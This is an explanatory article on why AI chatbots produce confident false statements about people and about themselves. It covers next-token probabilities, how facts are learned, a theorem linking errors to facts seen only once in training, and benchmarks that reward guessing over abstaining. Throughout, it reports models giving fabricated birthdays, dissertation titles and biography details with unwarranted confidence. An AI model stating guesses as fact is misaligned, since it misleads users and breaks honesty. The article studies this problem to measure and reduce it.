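# Why AI chatbots make confident errors about people and about themselves

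## How a language model writes about a person

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models, and people ask them about politicians, authors, job applicants, neighbours and themselves. The reply tends to be a tidy paragraph with dates, places and titles. Some of those details may be false, and nothing in the text marks which ones.

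Researchers usually call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination, although they disagree about the word and its scope. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve it for confident errors, meaning false statements that carry no sign of doubt. Chatbots also make confident errors about themselves, such as naming the wrong company as their maker. The same process produces both kinds of error, and one sentence about one person can show most of it.

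### A sentence, word by word

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

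Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Ilse Varnholt is an invented soil chemist who appears on the web in a faculty page and a few conference programmes. She was born in Kiel and studied at the University of Göttingen. A user asks a chatbot for a short biography of her, and the chatbot has so far written "She was". The probabilities below are also invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

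| Text so far | Probabilities for the next word |
|---|---|
| She was | born 0.90; all others 0.10 |
| She was born | in 0.91; on 0.06; all others 0.03 |
| She was born in | Hamburg 0.11; Munich 0.08; Berlin 0.08; Vienna 0.05; Kiel 0.03; other places 0.20; years 0.43; anything else 0.02 |
| She was born in Hamburg and studied at | the 0.96; all others 0.04 |
| … studied at the | University 0.97; all others 0.03 |
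| … studied at the University of | Hamburg 0.35; Göttingen 0.15; Munich 0.12; all others 0.38 |

The grammatical words and the type of the missing detail are both close to certain. For example, a place or a year follows "born in" with probability 0.98, but the particular place is highly uncertain.

Part of that spread is harmless. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024): doubt about which claim to make next (a birthplace or a birth year), doubt about wording ("art" or "painting"), and doubt about the value itself. Only the third bears on whether the claim is true. Their measure divides the total probability of words that mean the same as the chosen one by the total probability of words that would make the same type of claim. For Hamburg as a birthplace, this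 gives 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20. Multiplying that by the 0.35 for the university gives the pair "born in Hamburg, studied at Hamburg" a probability of 0.07. If the program wrote this sentence a hundred times, about seven versions would contain that pair and the rest would contain others, all in the same assured prose.

The university the model names also depends on the birthplace it has already given. Once the model has written "Hamburg", it uses that word as context like any other, which makes Hamburg's university more likely. A biography can therefore be consistent throughout even when its first detail was chosen at random.

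*A postmortem of three recent issues*, a September 2025 engineering report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how the program draws each word. The program computes a probability for each possible next word, then samples at random from that distribution. Before it samples, a filter called top-p sampling drops the least likely words and keeps only those whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Anthropic says the filter is meant to avoid nonsensical output, and it is well suited to that. After "She was born in", it removes "quickly" but keeps "Hamburg", "Munich" and "Vienna". Removing the randomness would not help, because a program that always took the most probable word would print "Hamburg" every time, even if she was born elsewhere.

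Current language models write gibberish only when something malfunctions. In August and September 2025, a faulty configuration gave high probabilities to tokens that hardly ever fit, and some people who had asked Claude a question in English found Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Otherwise, current models are "fluent by default", as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Older models were largely fluent too. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 and seldom found grammatical errors in the faulty summaries it examined from the better ones. When a user complains today that a chatbot wrote nonsense about someone, the text was most likely fluent but false.

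### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a model in two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, pretraining, as feeding the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When the model predicts wrongly, the training process adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result, called a base model, has been trained only to predict the next token in each document, so training rewards it equally for predicting a correct birthplace and a misprinted one.

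Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process with made-up people in *How do language models learn facts?*. They gave each person a unique name and six attributes (birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence), then trained small models on biographies generated from templates. Very early in training, the models learned how common each value was overall, such as how often each city occurred as a birthplace. Their progress then stalled, with predictions about as good as those of an ideal model that had no information on any individual. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The models began to connect names with their own attributes only after it ended.

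The researchers also tested names that had never occurred in training. The best available prediction for a stranger is the general spread of values, but as soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong values for strangers. These wrong predictions were generally less confident than predictions about people from the training data. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with 44 million parameters in the default version, and real web text is far messier than six templated facts, so the timing may well differ in a commercial system. The experiment does show that a model can learn what birthplaces look like well before it learns any particular person's birthplace.

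Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. This stage strongly affects whether the assistant answers a question about Varnholt or abstains, for example by replying "I don't know". Base models rarely express doubt, because most of the internet text they are trained on is written with authority. Yona and colleagues explain that teaching them to express it is difficult because a fixed set of examples cannot match what a particular model has stored. An example reply of "I don't know" trains false doubt if the model could have answered correctly, and a firm answer trains false confidence if it could not. They also cite growing evidence that post-training harms calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often those statements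 are true.

Even a well-calibrated model can lose many correct answers when it abstains to avoid errors. Suppose a system attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the errors. In a simulation with more realistic scores, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% through abstention meant giving up 52% of the correct answers. Developers move in both directions along this trade-off. In its 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

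### Memory and documents

A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone. Many chatbots add retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, for example through a web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access and other components.

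With retrieval, the model still predicts the next token, but the text it predicts from now includes the fetched page. If that page is Varnholt's faculty page, the probability of "Kiel" after "She was born in" might rise from 0.03 to 0.90, without any change to the model's weights.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for fifteen models on two tests, one answered from memory and one with a search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.8% of questions correctly from memory and 77.7% with search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The results suggest that a model's score from memory is a poor guide to its score with search, and that models still give a fair number of wrong answers when they can search. The gaps between the scores don't measure the benefit of search, because the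 two tests use different questions and the researchers picked the memory questions for their difficulty.

Some of the remaining errors come from misreading the source text. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the more capable models they tested. In 83 of them, the model had garbled the source text, and in the other 17 it had added outside information.

### Fluency, stated confidence and truth

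Readers easily confuse a sentence's fluency, stated confidence and truth. Fluency depends on grammar and coherence, stated confidence on wording, and truth on the facts. If a woman was born in Kiel and studied in Göttingen, "She was born in Hamburg" is fluent and confident but false. "I think it was Hamburg, but I'm not sure" is just as fluent and names the same wrong city, but it prompts the reader to check. "Born Kiel, study Göttingen, she" is true despite its bad grammar.

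When a person writes fluently and confidently, what they write is often also true, since someone who states a stranger's birthplace without qualification has usually looked it up. In the example above, the fluency comes from words with probabilities above 0.9, but the truth depends on two words with much lower probabilities. The wording is confident because biographies are seldom written any other way. The program displays "Hamburg" and "University" in the same type and discards the probabilities, so readers can't see which words were less likely.

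Yona and colleagues use the term "intrinsic uncertainty" for how likely a model is to give conflicting answers when asked the same question again. They want a model's wording to match this uncertainty, and they judge current models to be poor at this. Even with a perfect match, some confident errors would remain, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

A published hallucination rate may include answers in which the model openly expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues, who treat any answer as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

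### Kinds of error

A false sentence about Varnholt can come about in several ways, depending on what the training data contained.

| Kind of error | Invented example | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | She has two daughters. | Nothing about her family |
| Conflation | She designed a railway bridge over the Elbe. | An article about the bridge's designer, an engineer called Ilse Varnhold |
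| Misremembering | She studied at the University of Hamburg. | Her faculty page, which gives Göttingen |
| Repetition of a false source | She was born in 1959. | A conference programme that misprints 1957 as 1959 |

Ravichander and colleagues sort errors on a similar principle. In a Type A error, the model misremembers a fact that was correct in its pretraining data. A Type B error comes from a false statement in the data, or a true one taken out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, so the model fabricated the detail. The types can overlap, since pretraining data may include both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya. Conflation is not a separate type and could fall under A or B. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists entity confusion (mistaking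 one person or thing for another) and conflicting training data among the usual sources of factual error.

To find out which types occur, Ravichander and colleagues searched the training data for traces of the errors. When models gave US senators the wrong college, the correct one was often in the data (Type A). Llama 3 70B produced 29 non-existent software packages, and 21 of their names appeared in the data, often for something else, such as a file in one programmer's project (Type B). The researchers also asked models about the "famous meeting" of pairs such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. For the three models they analysed, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so a false source is an unlikely explanation. These attributions are rough because only one of the models whose packages they traced had public training data. For the others, the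 researchers searched public collections that may differ from what the developers used.

Misremembering is common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the missing detail and had it complete the passage or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different phrasings and from both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Obscurity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively.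 When allowed to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, models built to do so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Varnholt has no Wikipedia page, so a model would probably have stored less about her than about the facts in this test.

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but they can rephrase a question and ask it again. Kim and colleagues' test uses about ten rephrasings that add no hints. If any of them gets the right answer, the fact was accessible and the model applied it inconsistently. If none does, the fact is probably absent or inaccessible. However, the model can also give the right answer by chance. In the table above, Kiel has 0.03 of the 0.55 that goes to places, so ten random draws of a birthplace would include Kiel at least once about 43% of the time, even if the model had stored nothing about Varnholt.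 Kim and colleagues recommend running the test with little or no randomness in the choice of words, which reduces that risk.

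## A researcher's birthday: why training and testing reward guessing

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 11 May 2025 he and three co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, each time telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he finished in 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web.

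| Chatbot | Title it gave | University and year it gave |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |

All three titles and years are wrong, though each title would suit someone who works on machine learning. Newer models made the same kind of error six months later, in November 2025, when the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Their answers, all wrong, were a statistical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

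A revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It gives a two-part explanation. Pretraining produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even when the training data contain no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but the tests that developers use to compare models score a model higher if it guesses.

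### Telling valid text from errors

The first part of the argument links writing to classification, the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones. A model that cannot do this will also write false statements, and the researchers prove a minimum rate for these errors.

They start with the set of all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, and split it into valid texts V and errors E. The training data come from a probability distribution p that contains only valid texts. This assumption favours the model, since real training data include plenty of falsehoods. The pretrained model is another distribution over the same texts, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

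err = p̂(E)

The classification task is called "is-it-valid". Half of its examples come from p, with the label "valid". The other half are errors picked evenly from E, with the label "error". Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: it accepts a text as valid if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, then

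err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. The classifier accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts because the model gives them little probability, although they appear in real documents. Valid texts make up half the test, so if the rejected valid texts are 10% of the test, they are 20% of the training distribution. A calibrated model gives its low-probability texts about the same total probability as the training distribution does, here 20%. Each valid text among them gets at most 1/|E|, so very little of that 20% can go to valid texts, and the rest goes to errors.

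The two correction terms account for the small amounts left over in this reasoning. The term |V|/|E| is the largest total probability that the rejected valid texts can have. A birthday in a fixed format has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. For a yes-or-no question the term is at least 1, which makes the bound useless. The researchers prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

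The term δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If δ were large, one could lower the cross-entropy by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that factor. If training runs until no small adjustment lowers the cross-entropy, δ should therefore be near zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement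 learning.

The birthday of Ilse Varnholt, the invented soil chemist, is a simple test of the formula. Suppose a model has stored nothing about it and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. If the model had instead learned her birthday and gave it a probability of 0.99, the classifier would make no mistakes and the bound would fall below zero, so the theorem would not imply any errors.

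### Why spelling is learnable and birthdays are not

The bound matters only when err_iiv is large, which depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents, so a classifier trained on enough of them can reject "Greatings" even if that misspelling wasn't in its training data. A person's name or job doesn't indicate whether they were born on 8 August or 9 August, so examples of other people's birthdays don't help.

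OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to separate cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program, however advanced, could predict them for new photographs.

Some facts follow a pattern, but a particular model represents it badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. A better model avoids this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training data.

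### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many such facts there are. For a given type of question, such as when a certain person was born, a singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, not counting abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing and to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on the population frequencies of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next butterfly has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Species caught only once show that the sample has just begun to reach the rare ones, and their share of the catch estimates the "missing mass", the total probability of all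 the species not yet caught.

Birthdays work the same way. Suppose the pretraining data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the documents mention them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the data. A base model that imitates its data will give a date anyway and be right about once in 365 tries, so its overall error rate will be close to 20%.

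The errors in this argument are about people the data never covered. The model might have memorised all 20 million singletons perfectly. The argument uses them only to estimate how many people are missing from the data.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the order of events. Training cannot depend on birthdays that are absent from the data, so one can imagine drawing those birthdays at random after training has ended. For each missing person, any classifier then has an expected error of one half. If it rejects every date, it misses the true one, and if it accepts every date, it accepts all the false ones. Doubling that half gives back the missing mass. With a probability of at least 99%, the result is

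err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example with 100 million statements, the third term is about 0.015 and the bound is 18% if δ is zero. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to less than 8%. The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows by memorising every answer in the data and guessing evenly on the rest.

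This account explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong. It fits less well with a well-known type of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other people's reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. Their theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so the extra errors don't contradict it, but it doesn't explain them. The failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues measured may explain them.

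Miao and Kearns directly tested the relationship between hallucination, singletons and miscalibration in a 2026 study, and according to Kalai and colleagues, the results largely support it.

### Exams that never punish a guess

Pretraining alone cannot explain why a finished chatbot gives a date for Kalai's birthday. Post-training could teach it to say it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues list several methods that have reduced hallucination. They blame the remaining errors partly on tests that reward guessing.

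Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. On 10,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guessed would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it would still rank above a model that always abstained.

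The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses another AI model to mark replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

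Benchmarks matter because developers use the scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. The benchmarks don't train models themselves, and OpenAI accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how strongly they respond to it.

Results from two OpenAI models suggest that developers don't always favor the model that guesses more. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini as part of its next generation of models even though it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy.

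### How large the penalty should be

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the average score for a guess is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). If the examiner wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, setting t = L/(1 + L) gives L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for an answer at three levels of confidence, using this value of L.

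| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The *Nature* version uses 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer under a penalty of 3 and abstain under a penalty of 9. A much smaller penalty is enough to discourage blind guesses. For a stranger's birthday, q is 1/365, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

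The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have too. Kalai and colleagues add that test makers should state the penalty in the question itself, as exams do in their instructions. They call this an open rubric. With a closed rubric, which leaves the penalty unstated, a wrong answer could lose no points or nine, and no single level of caution suits both. They also want these rules in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the others still reward guessing.

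### Checking two answers against each other

The *Nature* paper tests whether open rubrics would change which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026 the researchers gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave using a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, then receives both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

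Each cell of the table shows the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Model | Correct, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Score, open rubric, no penalty | Score, open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
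| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

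The comparison without a penalty is less clean than the others. There the researchers instructed the models never to abstain, so they replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from this step.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right under the closed rubric and 46% when told to make its best guess every time. Its ordinary accuracy score therefore depended partly on how often it guessed. GPT-5-mini's score changed even more. When told to guess, it scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%, reversing their order.

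Stating a penalty also made the models abstain more, though not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. Abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored zero, and a model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold would average more than that. The models were answering many questions on which they were far less reliable than the instructions required.

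The experiment shows that the choice of rubric can determine whether a useful method looks good or bad. It doesn't show that closed rubrics led developers to train these models to guess. The check also fails to catch a model that gives the same wrong birthday twice.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues answer that this is true only of base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates, made of a database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything it cannot look up or calculate.

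The two sides differ mainly over whether the system must answer every question. If it must, it will make errors, because some answers are missing from any data it could have, and others, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, would take too much computation to find. A system that may abstain doesn't have to say anything false in either case.

The counterexample settles the logical question, but a system that refuses almost every question is of little use as a chatbot. The practical dispute is about how many good answers a general model must give up, and Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that the number can be large. It depends on how well a model can distinguish what it has stored from what it has not, an internal process that researchers have partly traced.

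The theorem allows for abstention through δ. In the example with a singleton rate of 20%, suppose the model says "I don't know" about everyone missing from its data, where real documents would give a date. Because its output no longer matches the training text, δ rises to about 0.2. This cancels the singleton rate, and the bound falls to zero. The mismatch makes the model badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but it could still be well calibrated in the more usual sense, with probabilities that match how often its statements are true.

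The theorem simplifies a real chatbot's situation in other ways. It assumes that facts are random and independent of one another, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as those questions are answered in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when some of these assumptions fail. They also count a whole biography as one error if any detail is false, which is much cruder than checking each fact.

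Web search can supply a missing birthday, but if it finds nothing, a guess still scores higher on average than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. OpenAI says accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search ability, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics also have a weakness, because chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. Someone who asks for a neighbour's birthday doesn't add that a wrong date loses three points, so the model has to infer from the question alone how much an error would matter.

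### Whether newer models guess less

The most recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

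The company's definition of the hallucination rate differs from the everyday meaning of the term:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it measures the tendency to guess. A separate net score, from −100 to 100, subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

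Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Out of every hundred questions, it failed to get 21 right and gave wrong answers to about 12 of those, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they gave wrong answers to no more than about four or five questions in a hundred.

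The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In its summary, OpenAI gives a reason why small models can do well here. A model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Any model could also get a hallucination rate of 0% by abstaining on every question, though its net score would then be 0.

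The hallucination rate can also make a model look worse when it has improved. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to six questions it now leaves unanswered, it would still give 12 wrong answers in a hundred, but this rate would rise from 57% to 80%, or 12 of the 15 questions it didn't answer correctly.

Scores from version 1.1 are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. Scores within the first version changed greatly in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, the same as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The next release's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed almost every time, with a rate of 92%. Its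 successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September.

By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. When Claude Fable 5 set a record net score in June 2026, Artificial Analysis credited its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

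Newer models give a better balance of right and wrong answers than older ones. According to Artificial Analysis, the best net scores were only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version. Newer models do better partly because they store more facts. Whether they also guess less depends on the developer. Google's newest models rarely guess on this test, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic have given a wrong answer about half the time when they didn't know the right one.

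Some scoring has changed in the way Kalai and colleagues want. In Artificial Analysis's overall index for ranking models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%, so wrong guesses now lower a model's score on a prominent leaderboard. Some developers' models have become more cautious, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the reason.

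## Biographies of famous and obscure people, checked fact by fact

Kalai and colleagues' theorem counts a biography with one wrong month as an error, just as it does an entirely invented one. Most readers would rather know how much of a biography is false, and which parts. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to measure this, which OpenAI and others have since adapted.

### Splitting a biography into facts

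FActScore measures a biography's factual precision, which is the share of its facts that a trusted source supports. Researchers ask a model for a biography, split the text into atomic facts, and check each one against the source. They check facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence often mixes truth and error. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them combined supported facts with unsupported ones.

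Ilse Varnholt, the invented soil chemist, has no Wikipedia article, so her faculty page can serve as the source. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Varnholt is a soil chemist who was born in Hamburg and studied at the University of Göttingen. She designed a railway bridge over the Elbe and has two daughters."

| Atomic fact | Faculty page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt is a chemist. | Professor of soil chemistry | Supported |
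| She works on soil. | Professor of soil chemistry | Supported |
| She was born in Hamburg. | Born in Kiel | Not supported |
| She studied at the University of Göttingen. | Studied in Göttingen | Supported |
| She designed a railway bridge over the Elbe. | No mention | Not supported |
| She has two daughters. | No mention | Not supported |

Three of the six facts have support, so the text scores 50%. A stricter rule that accepted only flawless sentences would give it zero. In general, for a text y with a list of atomic facts A and a source C,

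f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the people it gives an answer about, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If the chatbot's next biography has 20 facts and the source supports 18 of them, the chatbot's score is the average of 50% and 90%, which is 70%, even though the source supports 21 of the 26 facts in total (81%).

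### The scores of 2023

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia articles, covering many nationalities, professions and levels of fame. They asked three systems for a biography of each person and hired freelancers to check the facts against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Where two freelancers labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

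The last three columns of the table show the results of checking the facts in the biographies that each system did write. The shares in the final two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| System | Answered | Facts per biography | Supported (FActScore) | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 43% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 32% | 10% |
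| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 12% | 16% |

PerplexityAI searched the web, so it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its score is lower partly because irrelevant facts count against a system, and it often pasted in search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its precision rises to about 85%, ChatGPT's to about 65% and InstructGPT's to about 49%.

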